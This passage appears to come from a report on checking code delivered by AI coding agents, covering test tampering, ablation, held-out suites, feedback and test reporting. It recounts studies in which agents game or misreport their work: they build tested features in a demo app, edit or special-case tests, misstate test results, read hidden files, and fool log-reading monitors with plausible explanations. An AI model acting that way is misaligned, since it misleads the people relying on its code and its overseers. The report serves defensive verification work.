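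In the full audit, Yao and colleagues handle such cases by comparing models. If the request states a requirement, any attempt that violates it is wrong. If the request only implies the requirement and more than half of the models usually ignore it, Yao and colleagues attribute the failure to the request and don't count it. This protects reasonable alternatives, but they acknowledge that it can also excuse a mistake most models share. For someone commissioning software, unanimous failure on a new test is a good reason to reread the specification. In this case, one sentence defining the flag would have resolved the ambiguity.

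### Wrong answers that contest judges accepted

In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) searched for wrong programs among 20,375 human-written solutions that the Japanese contest site AtCoder had accepted after running its hidden tests. For each of 106 problems, an agent received only the problem statement and one accepted solution, and built a set of difficult inputs. The researchers then ran the solutions on these inputs. They found 589 wrong solutions (2.9%) with inputs from OpenAI's Codex, and 906 (4.4%) with the combined inputs from five agents.

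This rate is far below TestJack's 34%, but the two studies differ in almost everything that could affect the rate. Contest problems are small and precisely worded, people wrote the solutions, and the hidden tests come from experts. TestJack's agent also reads each program before writing tests for it.

The study is valuable mostly for how it confirmed that a solution was wrong. The researchers took each expected answer from eight accepted solutions and checked doubtful cases against a larger group. Codex's inputs first led to 729 repeatable failures, but the researchers withdrew 125 of them because most of the larger group agreed with the solution that had been marked wrong. All but two of those 125 came from one problem, where the original eight solutions had given a wrong answer. The researchers withdrew another 15 because the answers differed only by rounding.

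The input also had to be valid under the problem statement. If a problem rules out circular dependencies in a list of tasks, a solution that fails on a circular list can still be correct. For each problem, a model wrote a program to check whether inputs were valid, working from the problem statement and without seeing the inputs to be checked. Across the five agents, this check removed 1,094 solutions that had been flagged as wrong and left 906. People then examined 203 of the findings and overturned none.

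Using the agents' inputs together with the official tests is better than using either alone. When the researchers reran the official tests on solutions that AtCoder had rejected for wrong answers or crashes, the tests caught 93.6% of them. Each agent's inputs caught between 91.9% and 93.2%. The official tests caught 1,136 wrong solutions that Codex's inputs missed.

Running the tests while writing them appears to help. In a separate experiment with recent problems from Codeforces, another contest site, an agent that could run programs and revise its inputs caught 90% of 62 wrong solutions. The same model caught 67% when it had to write all its inputs in one response. The agent also used more computing power, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of feedback.

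Xie and colleagues left out problems with more than one valid answer, such as splitting a bill, because accepted solutions to them can give different answers and all be correct.

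## Confirming that the tests are unaltered and exercise the delivered code

A pass is worthless if the check ran on something other than the delivered code, even if the check rejects wrong programs and accepts correct ones. Suppose a company orders a bill-splitting library for its phone app. The tests open a demonstration web page, enter bills and compare the displayed shares with the expected ones. An agent writes a correct splitter inside the demonstration page and leaves F2 in the library. Every test passes, but the phone app uses the library, so the last person on a long bill still overpays.

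A pass is equally worthless if the tests loaded an old copy of the library still on the machine, or if the agent changed the expected answers to match its code.

### Five steps before relying on a pass

The person who receives the code, or someone acting for them, can rule out most of these problems in five steps:

1. Restore the tests from a trusted copy, such as the version in the repository before the agent started. The copy should include the fixtures (the data and set-up code that tests rely on), the settings that decide which tests run, and the program that runs them. An agent that can edit the test runner can produce a pass without touching a test.
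2. Review every change the agent made to these files, and keep only those that the specification supports.
3. Build the delivered code in a clean environment, meaning a new machine or container that holds only the delivered files and the other software they list as necessary. This exposes code that works only because of something the agent left on its own machine.
4. Use the product through its public interface, as a customer would. For the bill-splitter, that means installing the library in an empty project and splitting a few bills with it.
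5. Disable a part of the delivered code in a spare copy and confirm that tests fail. If the library's splitting function returns only zeros and every test still passes, the pass is no evidence about the library.

The second step takes judgement, because agents sometimes have good reasons to change a test. Suppose a test expects 100 cents split among three people to give 34, 33 and 33, in that order. Changing the test to accept any order repairs a false oracle, but changing the expected answer to 33, 33 and 33 makes the test pass on F1's bug. An agent might report either change as "updated one test". Running the original tests on the new code as well gives a short list of failures, and the agent should be able to justify each one from the specification.

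Someone other than the agent should do the final test run, because agents can make false claims about their own testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists a case in which Claude said it had tested its work end to end when it had not.

### A near-perfect score for an unused library

*Building to the Test*, by three Microsoft researchers, shows that agents can put working code in the wrong place even when the tests are sound. The researchers asked agents to rebuild a table component from Fluent UI, the interface library Microsoft uses in Office 365 and Teams. The original is about 5,800 lines long and uses React, a framework for building web interfaces. The agents had to deliver a reusable library for Angular, another such framework. They could read and run the original, which served as the specification.

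The researchers wrote 222 tests that operate a table in a web browser, for example by clicking a column header and checking the order of the rows. A browser can't display a library on its own, so the tests ran on a demonstration app that was supposed to use the library. The original passed all 222.

The agent was GitHub Copilot's command-line tool, running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which newer models have since replaced. Each model made three attempts under each of three conditions. In one, it had no access to the tests. In the other two, it could run them and see each test's name and result, but not the test code. The instructions for only one of these two conditions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal".

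| Condition | Model | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs with tested features outside the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | Claude Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| No tests | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Tests, with the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Tests, with the warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
| Tests, without the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
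| Tests, without the warning | GPT-5.5 | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries, lacking between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. They had checked their work with unit tests, which run small pieces of code separately, and these missed much of what happens when someone uses the table. One agent considered a fuller test in a browser but decided that its unit tests covered the logic, and its library failed 33 of the 222 tests.

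With the tests available, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. The exception, at 161, was a GPT-5.5 run that never used the tests and finished in about nine minutes. In seven of the 11 high-scoring runs, at least one of four main features (selecting rows, sorting them, resizing columns and moving around with the keyboard) worked only because the agent had written it into the demonstration app. This was true of 20 of the 28 features in those seven runs. For 12 of the 20, the library contained its own version, which the app never used. For the other eight, the library had no working version.

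In the most extreme run, GPT-5.5 put everything in one 1,758-line file and delivered no library, but its final message listed "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing" and reported that 222 tests had passed. When the researchers ran the tests themselves, they counted 221.

The tests did help when the agent used the library throughout. Claude's four such runs all scored 222, compared with 165 to 189 without the tests, although they took much longer. But the four resulting libraries all lacked the package description that Angular developers normally use to publish a library, which Claude had included in all three libraries it wrote without the tests. Trying to install the library in an empty project would have exposed the omission.

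The researchers argue that the demonstration app doesn't explain the result, since any interface library needs an app to display it. This is only partly convincing, because the tests ran on an app that the agent supplied. The agent had a reason to build the features the tests checked, but could put them in the app instead of the library. If the researchers had supplied the app and connected it to each library, tests of missing features would have failed, and the libraries' unused versions of other features would have run for the first time.

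They did this for the six runs without tests and made a similar mistake themselves. For one GPT-5.5 library, their app supplied keyboard navigation that the library lacked. They noticed this by comparing the app with the React original, and removing the extra code lowered the score from 170 to 148. A tester who writes an app to test a library should therefore put as little code in the app as possible.

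The agents' notes are weak evidence of intent. In one run, GPT-5.5 planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe" and delivered a library without three of the four features. Claude also wrote of finding the "minimum implementation needed" for the tests, but its delivery in that run was sound, and the app used the library for everything. A reviewer who relied on such remarks would have wrongly distrusted Claude's work.

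The study covers one component, one agent program and two models, with three runs for each combination. It shows that a near-perfect score can come from code outside the product, but the researchers leave open how often this happens elsewhere. It also provides little evidence about the value of the warning, because the two sets of instructions differed in several other ways and GPT-5.5 moved features into the app under both.

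### What disabling the library revealed

To confirm which code the tests were running, the researchers used ablation. They replaced the library method that implemented a feature with one that did nothing, left the rest of the program unchanged, and reran that feature's tests.

Two runs had passed all 29 tests for resizing columns. When the researchers disabled resizing in GPT-5.5's library, all 29 still passed, because the app had its own resizing code. The same change to Claude's library made 12 of the 29 fail. Disabling the 12 unused features likewise affected no tests. For comparison, the researchers disabled keyboard navigation in two libraries that the app did use, and passing tests fell from 34 to 19 in one and from 34 to 27 in the other.

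A part can therefore be in use even if most of its tests still pass after the change. The 17 resizing tests that still passed on Claude's library probably checked things that don't require the column's width to change, such as whether the handle appeared. The warning sign is that removing a part causes no failures at all.

That result means either that the tests never run the code or that they run it without checking what it does. For example, a test that checks only that the bill-splitter returned something would still pass. In either case, the pass is no evidence about that part of the code. If the tests don't run the code, someone has to connect them to it, and if they don't check the result, they need a better oracle.

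Ablation resembles mutation analysis, but it removes a whole function instead of changing one detail. A few trials can cover a product's main parts, but they show only whether the tests depend on each part, not whether the tests would detect a subtle fault in it.

This check also can't reveal a missing part, since there is nothing to disable. For the eight features that the libraries lacked, the researchers relied on reading the code for calls to the library. A mention of the library was not enough, because some apps imported only its type definitions, which describe the form of the data and do nothing when the program runs.

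### When the agent changes the tests

If an agent changed a test, a reviewer can discount the pass without knowing why. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly says that when evaluating AI models, a measurement's validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen team at Alibaba, gives a rough idea of how often such changes occur. An automated reviewer examined the logs of a Qwen model's attempts at software tasks used for training, and labelled behaviours that could let the model pass without honestly solving the task.

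| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with tests or expected answers | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the program that runs the evaluation | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Shaping the patch to suit the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Retrieving a finished solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
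| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| All attempts | – | 60.0% |

Attempts that involved tampering passed less often than average. The Qwen team attributes this to its protected environment, which reduced the benefit of these shortcuts. Another possible reason is that models tamper more when they are stuck. The percentages come from one model during training and depend on the automated reviewer's labels.

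Some of these behaviours are a problem only in benchmarks. A programmer who finds and applies an existing fix for a bug has often done the job well, but a benchmark that allows this no longer measures programming ability. Cursor, which sells a code editor and its own coding models, found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 91.2% on one benchmark in the usual environment and 82.0% in a stricter one. It concluded that standard scores can reflect both coding ability and access to known fixes. Cursor competes with Anthropic, which makes Claude, but it also reports that its own model had the largest gap on another benchmark. Tampering with tests makes the result unreliable in ordinary work too.

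Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how models behave when code that follows the specification can't pass the tests. They changed the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the specification, either replacing one expected answer or adding a second that conflicted with the first. For the bill-splitter, a test might require 100 cents split between two people with equal weights to give 50 and 51. A correct program would fail this test, so a pass shows that the agent violated the specification. The instructions told agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one.

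GPT-5 passed 76% of SWE-bench tasks (real GitHub issues) with one replaced answer and 54% of those with conflicting answers. On small programming puzzles with one replaced answer, it passed only 2.9%. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so these rates are out of date, but the study's findings on how models passed are still useful.

On the SWE-bench tasks with conflicting answers, more than 79% of the passes by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder came from editing the tests. Restoring the original tests would undo those edits. GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, also often left the tests alone and wrote code that handled them as special cases. Restoring the tests would not remove that code, so a reviewer also has to read the code and try inputs that the agent has not seen.

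Letting agents end the task by asking for a human cut GPT-5's rate on conflicting tests from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but changed Claude Opus 4.1's much less. Instructions also mattered. GPT-5 passed 92% of puzzles with conflicting tests under one set of instructions and 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop and report flawed tests. Anyone who gives an agent tests should therefore tell it what to do if the tests contradict the specification.

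Having another model read the logs is less reliable than comparing the test files with a trusted copy, which finds every edit to them, however plausible the explanation. Two Claude models that Zhong and colleagues used as monitors caught 86% to 89% of the violations on the puzzles, but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed a faulty test and explained it as a way of staying compatible with older versions. The monitor accepted the explanation, and the researchers couldn't tell whether Opus had misunderstood the task.

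*Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* argues that such experiments show whether models exploit bad specifications, not how they behave on realistic problems. But it also reports that models exploited the evaluation on GSO, a benchmark of realistic code-optimization tasks with no impossible tests. *EvilGenie* (2025) likewise observed explicit reward hacking by Codex and Claude Code. Tests can also conflict with specifications without being designed to, as with the overly strict tests Aggarwal and Hu found in SWE-bench Verified.

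Published rates for recent models are scarce. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20% when the instructions discouraged cheating. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45% and 37.5%, respectively. Anthropic used its own test, so these rates are not comparable with those from *ImpossibleBench*. Neither Anthropic's June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 nor its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has a section on impossible coding tasks, so it is hard to tell whether the rate has continued to fall.

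Such figures can also be wrong. In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) corrected the figures for impossible tasks it had published in the system card for Claude Opus 4.

### A test runner that failed valid tests

A faulty test runner can make correct code look wrong. In Sion and April's study, 282 tests crashed because the runner called them without arguments. These tests were templates, which a testing tool normally fills in with several sets of values.

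The effect on release decisions was much larger than the effect on the detection of faults. All 15 of the builder's programs were correct, but a gate that required every test to pass would have blocked most of them:

| Source of the tests | Correct programs blocked, faulty runner | Correct programs blocked, repaired runner |
|---|---|---|
| The builder | 0 of 15 | Not reported |
| Claude verifier, specification only | 13 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
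| Claude verifier, specification and code | 11 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Claude verifier, specification then code | 14 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| GPT-5.5 verifier, specification then code | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The error messages reported missing arguments, which showed the real cause of the crashes. The verdicts alone could have led someone to conclude wrongly that the builder's code was bad, or that independent verifiers write mostly useless tests. Running the tests on the reference implementation did not prevent the second mistake, because the researchers took the crashes as evidence of bad tests.

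Sion and April recommend that a test runner reject tests it can't execute instead of reporting them as failures. A simple way to check a runner is to give it one test that should pass, one that should fail, and one of each special kind in the suite, such as a template with several sets of values. An unexpected result then points to a fault in the runner before anyone blames the code or the tests.

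The builder had noticed the fault during the study. When it received the failures for the room-booking service, it replied that the tests had crashed because the runner called them without their arguments, and left its code unchanged. *FeatureArc* found that agents often dismiss failing tests without evidence, but the builder gave a reason that anyone could have checked by reading the error message.

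## Withholding tests and deciding how much feedback to give

Without the error messages, the builder in Sion and April's study would have known only that its program had failed, and it might have changed correct code. An agent whose code is wrong needs details too, but every detail about a held-out test makes it easier for the agent to write code that passes only that test.

Suppose F2, which gives the last person the whole remainder, fails a held-out test, and the agent receives the shrunken case of 2 cents split among three people. It adds a rule: if there are three people and two spare cents, the last two people get one each. The new program, F5, splits every three-person bill correctly, so it passes the test that F2 failed, but it still splits 3 cents among four people as 0, 0, 0 and 3.

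### Four levels of feedback

| Level | What the agent learns about F2 | Help with the repair | What leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | None | Nothing |
| Pass or fail | The program failed | A reason to look again, but not where | One yes-or-no answer |
| Name of the failing test | "spare_cents_three_people" failed | The feature to look at | Which test failed, and whatever its name describes |
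| Minimal counterexample | 2 cents among three people gave 0, 0 and 2, which breaks the one-cent rule | A failure the agent can reproduce | The input, and often the right answer |

Sion and April chose the last level. Their verifier gives the builder the input, the program's behaviour and the guarantee it violated, but not the test code or a suggested fix. After each repair, the verifier reruns all its tests. The builder gets at most three rounds and may reject a counterexample that contradicts the specification. All the builder's programs were correct from the start, so the study can't show how well counterexamples guide repairs. The mistaken counterexamples didn't make any of these programs incorrect.

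### What a bare rejection achieves

Cuadron and Gupta tested the second and third levels on BOBA-Bench's chains of 20 requests. If the code failed a hidden test after a request, the agent received the specification again with a message that external verification had failed. It then had one chance to repair the code before the next request.

On average, the message raised the share of chains that ended with every test passing from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3 and was statistically clear for seven of the ten models. The share of chains in which a passing test broke at some point also rose, by 3 to 9 points, but this increase was clear for only four models. Cuadron and Gupta attribute the breakage to each repair starting in a new conversation, where the agent has to rediscover how the code works.

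The tests that triggered the message also graded the repair, so a repair fitted to those tests would have counted as a success. Fitting was difficult because the agents never saw the test code. A related experiment with five models also gives some evidence that the repairs were real. The next request failed 3% to 12% of the time after a repair and 23% to 31% of the time when the mistake remained. Part of this difference may be because mistakes are easier to repair in easier projects.

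Cuadron and Gupta used two models to compare the bare message with one that named the failing tests. In this comparison, the agent continued the conversation in which it had made the mistake.

| Feedback | Mistakes repaired by GPT-5.6 | Mistakes repaired by Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rejection, one round | 30% | 29% |
| Failing tests named, one round | 46% | 47% |
| Bare rejection, three rounds | 44% | 48% |
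| Bare rejection, eight rounds | 54% | 59% |

One rejection that named the failing tests achieved about as much as three that gave no details. No round after the fourth added more than 3 points, and over 40% of the mistakes remained after all eight rounds. Test names can be informative. In the Cleo example, the failing tests were test_argument_decorator and test_option_decorator, which point directly to the broken markers.

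The advantage was larger when each repair began in a new conversation. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its mistakes when it knew the names, 16.8% after one bare rejection and 28.8% after four. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 37.1%, 12.6% and 14.4%. But about 12% of the repair rounds with names broke an existing test, compared with 7% and 5% after a bare rejection, because the agents changed more code.

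### Counterexamples and explanations

Evidence is mixed on whether showing a model a counterexample helps more than only naming the requirement it violated. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a language model answered 65 questions about how a machine must act to stay safe, and a solver rejected its wrong answers. Adding a concrete counterexample raised the repair rate by 18.5 points compared with naming only the violated requirements. These questions were about requirements, so the result may not carry over to code.

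*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) compared counterexamples with written diagnoses of what was wrong in the code. The diagnoses led to better programs in ten of twelve settings, and adding counterexamples brought no consistent benefit. The comparison is biased towards diagnoses, because the reviewing models supplied a counterexample in only 27% and 51% of their reviews. Still, 82% of the correct bug diagnoses pointed to specific code, which a failing input can't do.

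A small experiment in *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) suggests the same. On one task, showing the agent only the error sometimes led to a complete repair and sometimes made the code worse, while explaining the cause worked in all five attempts. The researchers had selected cases where the agent was stuck on a wrong solution, so this is not a typical success rate.

Precise feedback is not always useful, however. Liang and colleagues asked models to write contest tests and told them which faulty programs each earlier input had exposed, identifying the programs only by codes. For comparison, they also scrambled the codes. On one set of tasks, one model scored 2.0 points higher with the real codes than with the scrambled ones, and the other scored 0.3 points higher. Neither difference was enough to show whether the real information helped. The models may not have been able to make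 much sense of the codes.

A good compromise for someone commissioning software is to name the violated claim without giving the input that violated it. If the feedback is "Some shares are more than one cent from their exact proportion", F2's author knows what to look for but has no specific bill to write a special case for. None of these studies tested this exact form of feedback on code.

### When the rejection is wrong

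When a check wrongly rejects correct code, agents try to repair code that already works. Cuadron and Gupta measured this effect by rejecting correct submissions at random, using 100 chains and two models that kept a single conversation throughout.

| Supervisor | Chains completed by GPT-5.6 | Chains completed by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 49% |
| Rejects only wrong work | 60% | 64% |
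| Also rejects one correct submission in ten | 58% | 64% |
| Also rejects every other correct submission | 47% | 53% |

Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered scores by at most 2 points, with a margin of error of about ±7 points. The agents nearly always changed something after a false alarm, but they broke correct work less than 2% of the time. The risk was higher in new conversations, where, at the same false-alarm rate, 3.5% to 11.4% of the needless repairs made a passing test fail.

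Rejecting every second correct submission removed most of the gain. That rate is realistic for an unchecked suite, since the Claude verifiers' tests in Sion and April's study rejected about half of the correct programs even with a working test runner. A suite should therefore be checked to confirm that it accepts correct programs before its verdicts go to an agent.

### How a held-out suite wears out

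Each result reported from a held-out suite can influence the next version of the code, so the suite becomes a weaker check each time somebody uses it. A short calculation gives an upper bound on this effect.

Suppose someone draws n tests independently from the situations the program will meet in real use. The program's pass rate on these tests is an estimate of its true success rate. For a program written without any information about the tests, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two rates differ by t or more:

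chance of an error of t or more ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

Now suppose the agent asks k questions about the suite and gets a yes-or-no answer to each. There are 2^k possible sequences of answers. The agent's final program can depend on the tests only through those answers, so it must be one of at most 2^k programs. (If the agent makes random choices, this holds for each set of choices.)

The union bound says that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate chances. The chance that any of the 2^k programs has a pass rate that is off by t or more is therefore at most 2^k × 2e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to d, the risk one is willing to accept, and solving for t gives

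t = √((k ln 2 + ln(2/d)) / (2n))

For 200 tests and a 5% risk, the limits are:

| How the final program came about | Largest error the calculation allows |
|---|---|
| No answers about the suite | 0.10 |
| 10 pass-or-fail answers | 0.16 |
| 100 pass-or-fail answers | 0.43 |
| Best of 100 programs written before any answers | 0.14 |

After 100 answers, the calculation still allows for a program that passes every test but fails in 43% of real uses. Choosing among 100 finished programs also uses the suite 100 times, but it is much safer. This choice has only 100 possible results instead of 2^100, so ln 100 replaces k ln 2 in the formula.

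A loop that stops at the first pass is equally safe if the agent learns only "fail" before then. With at most 100 answers, the loop can end in only 101 ways, either with a pass after 0 to 99 failures or with 100 failures, so the limit is again 0.14. Pass-or-fail answers do the most damage when the agent keeps revising after both passes and failures, for example when it learns from each answer whether its latest edit improved the hidden score.

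More detailed feedback uses up the suite faster. If tests are identified only by number and each answer identifies one failing test or reports that there is none, ten answers raise the limit to 0.38. A single report listing the result of every test raises it to 0.60. Descriptive names and counterexamples can reveal even more because they disclose what the tests contain.

### What the calculation leaves out

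Real test suites violate the main assumption that tests are drawn independently from real use. Someone chooses the tests, often several for one feature, and deliberately includes rare cases. Two hundred tests of ten features may give little more information than ten tests, and their pass rate is a poor estimate of how often users will see a failure. The figures above therefore show how quickly feedback can make a suite unreliable, but they are not error margins for an actual project.

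The calculation also assumes that the agent uses the answers in the worst possible way. People who reuse held-out data often overfit much less than this worst case. In a Kaggle machine-learning competition with 1,785 submissions, *The Ladder* (2015) found that the leading entries' scores on the data used for feedback were close to their scores on separate final data. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites further studies in which the ranking of models changed little on new data. But the Kaggle competition had 12,000 test cases, far more than most software test suites, and a stable ranking doesn't mean the scores were accurate.

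Agents can overfit more when they are told to maximise a score. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), Claude-based research agents had access to validation data and were told to maximise their score on it at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the result on that data was more than 10% better than on data they had never used. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) reports that frontier models also exploit an evaluation during repeated search without being prompted to cheat.

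### Reusing held-out data safely

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to ask many questions about the same held-out data. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that they are close. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. Once it has done this a set number of times, it stops answering.

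For code, the visible tests would take the place of the training data. An agent whose visible and held-out scores agreed would learn almost nothing about the held-out tests. But the mathematical guarantee needs far more tests than most projects have. By the paper's formula, it takes about a million held-out tests to keep the answers to ten questions within 10 percentage points of the truth, with a budget of one and a 5% risk. Anyone who can generate that many tests can usually generate new ones instead of reusing them.

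Dwork and colleagues' other algorithm, SparseValidate, is simpler: it answers yes-or-no questions and caps how many answers may report a failure. If at most five of 100 answers are failures, there are about 79 million possible sequences of answers instead of 2^100, and the limit for 200 tests falls from 0.43 to 0.23. A suite that mostly reports passes therefore loses its reliability slowly, provided that its owner stops using it after a few failures.

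### Keeping the tests out of the agent's reach

An agent may find information that nobody meant to give it. In their first run of the false-alarm experiment, Cuadron and Gupta accidentally left the schedule of false alarms in a folder the agents could open. GPT-5.6 read at least one of these files in 13% to 19% of attempts. It resubmitted its code unchanged after 11.3% of false alarms in that run, compared with 1.4% in a repeat run with the folder sealed. Held-out tests should therefore run on a separate machine or in a container that the agent can't open.

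StrongDM, which makes software for managing access to computer systems, keeps many of its acceptance checks away from its coding agents. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes how the company's three-person AI team lets agents write all the code, without human review. The agents soon learned to pass narrow tests with shortcuts such as "return true". If tests were stored with the code, an agent could also rewrite them to match its program.

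The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish, and "often stored [them] outside the codebase". A language model judges the results, and the team measures what share of the attempts would probably satisfy a user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the agents built imitations of services such as Slack and Jira.

In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) compares the scenarios to aggressive testing by an outside quality-assurance team. He visited the team in October 2025 and saw working demonstrations, but he doubts that the method is worthwhile if it costs $20,000 a month per engineer, as the team's advice on spending implies. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* questions the absence of human code review in security software. McCarthy's account shows that a team can work this way,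 but it gives no defect rates, so readers can't judge how well the method catches wrong code. It also doesn't explain how much the agents learn when a scenario fails.

### A working routine

The easiest way to give an agent useful feedback and still keep a sound final check is to have two test suites for the same specification. The agent can receive counterexamples from the repair suite as often as it needs them. The acceptance suite uses different inputs, and the agent learns as little as possible about it. The organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition for AI reasoning, adopted a similar division. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that participants had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks, which created a risk of overfitting. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the next version, which had 120 tasks for scores during the competition and another 120 for the final result.

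*ExecCritic* (2026) applies the same idea to training agents that repair code. For each task, the agent sees the output of one test but not the test's source code. A patch that passes only this test earns just 0.2 points, while one that also passes the official evaluation earns 1.0, or 1.5 if it needed no revision.

If a general rule can check the output, the acceptance suite can use a new random seed after each submission to generate thousands of bills that can't have influenced the program. The agent may still learn what kind of bills to expect, and F5 passes any number of new bills if they all have three people.

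The person in charge should also set the number of acceptance attempts in advance. Three is a reasonable limit because the benefit of repeated rejection fell quickly in BOBA-Bench. Every submitted version counts towards the limit, including those from other agents. A program that manages agents must not use acceptance results to choose between versions, or it will favour whatever suits those tests, as AIDE did with the visible tests when it chose the lookup table. Similarly, *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) warns that held-out data becomes part of the search if people keep consulting it and revising their method in response.

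When a program fails acceptance, the tester can first tell the agent which claim the program violated. If the agent still can't find the fault, the tester can give it the failing case and move that test to the repair suite, where it will catch the same mistake in later versions. The acceptance suite then needs a replacement that tests the same claim in a different way. For example, after disclosing the bill of 2 cents split among three people, the tester might add a bill of 5 cents split among seven people with unequal weights. If the agent's last permitted attempt fails, someone should read the code and the specification before the agent tries again, and the next version needs new acceptance tests.

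## When test totals mislead and how to report them

Agents usually report their test results as one total, such as "all 1,200 tests pass". Even if nobody altered the tests and the agent never saw the held-out ones, readers can't tell from the total how many different mistakes the tests could have caught.

### What 1,200 tests can contain

Suppose an agent delivers F2, the bill-splitter that gives the last person the whole remainder, with that message. The tests turn out to be these:

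| Tests | What they do | Result on F2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Split each total from 1 to 1,000 cents between two people with equal weights, and check all three claims in the specification | Pass |
| 120 | Split bills among three to forty people, and check only that the program returns a list | Pass |
| 50 | Split bills among three to forty people, and check that the shares add up | Pass |
| 30 | Compare long bills with answers worked out by hand | Skipped as too slow |

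The 1,000 two-person tests are almost all repeats. F1 fails the 500 with odd totals, and F3, which has two hard-coded answers, fails 999. But a single test, splitting 101 cents between two people, rejects both programs, and F2 passes all 1,000. A tester can find such repetition by running the suite on a few wrong programs and noting which tests fail on each. The share of wrong programs rejected, called the mutation score, is a better summary than the number of tests.

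A suite with a large total can also leave a kind of input untested. Listing the kinds of input the specification allows, with the number of tests for each, shows any gaps. For the bill-splitter, these kinds include bills with more than two people, unequal weights, a weight of zero, and fewer cents than people. Even with 1,200 tests, the suite above may contain no bill with a weight of zero.

The 30 skipped tests are the only ones that could have exposed F2. Testing tools usually list skipped tests separately, but an agent that sees no failures may report that everything passed. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping the name and result of every test, along with the logs, so that a reader can tell a real pass from a skipped test or a misread result. According to their summary of UTBoost, a study of the SWE-bench benchmarks, correcting the program that reads the test logs changed the verdicts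 on 64 patches in one set of tasks and 79 in another, overlapping set, even though no test had changed.

Totals also give every failure the same weight. A program that passes 1,199 of 1,200 tests scores 99.9% whether the one failure is a misspelt error message or a customer charged twice. No number of correct two-person bills makes up for F2 charging one person for everyone else. Whoever commissions the software should therefore decide in advance which requirements allow no failures.

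### Lines that run without being checked

Many teams report coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. For a change to existing code, the useful figure is the coverage of the lines that were added or modified:

changed-line coverage = changed lines that the tests run ÷ all changed lines that can run

Low coverage is more informative than high coverage. Tests can't detect a mistake in a line they never run, but they can run a line without checking its result. For example, the 120 tests that check only for a list could run every line of F2, which would give 100% coverage without checking any share.

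Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, studied 4,882 changes that five coding agents proposed to open-source projects. Of those that changed program code, 50.4% changed no tests. The researchers measured coverage for the accepted changes in projects they could build, 213 in Java and 1,664 in Python. The projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python, and for 64.8% of the Python changes they ran none of the changed lines.

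The agents' own tests often failed to raise coverage. Among changes that included tests, average coverage rose from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python, but coverage rose in only 23 of 64 Java changes and 136 of 605 Python changes. Of the changes without a gain, 42% in Java were already fully covered, compared with only 8% in Python. In about three quarters of the Python changes without a gain, the agent had added tests that missed the lines it changed. A message such as "added 12 tests, all passing" may therefore refer to tests that don't run the changed code.

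Code that handles errors was the least tested. In Python, 81% of the changed lines that deal with errors raised elsewhere in the program were never run by any test. The figure for Java was 86%, but it was based on only 43 lines. Codex wrote most of the changes in the original dataset, so the percentages may not hold for other agents. Even so, they suggest that a quick way to check an agent's code is to ask for the changed lines that no test runs and read the error handling first.

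### Wrong patches that passed

Benchmarks provide most of the evidence on how much a pass rate can differ from the true share of correct programs, because researchers can re-examine thousands of graded programs. In 2023, EvalPlus added many generated inputs to HumanEval, a benchmark of small programming exercises. According to Wu and colleagues, the larger suites exposed wrong programs that the original tests had accepted.

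Later studies did the same for patches to real projects. Each row below concerns patches that had passed the official tests of SWE-bench Verified:

| Study | Patches re-examined | Rejected | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchDiff | 877 | 68 (7.8%) | Ran all the developers' tests, not only those the benchmark selects |
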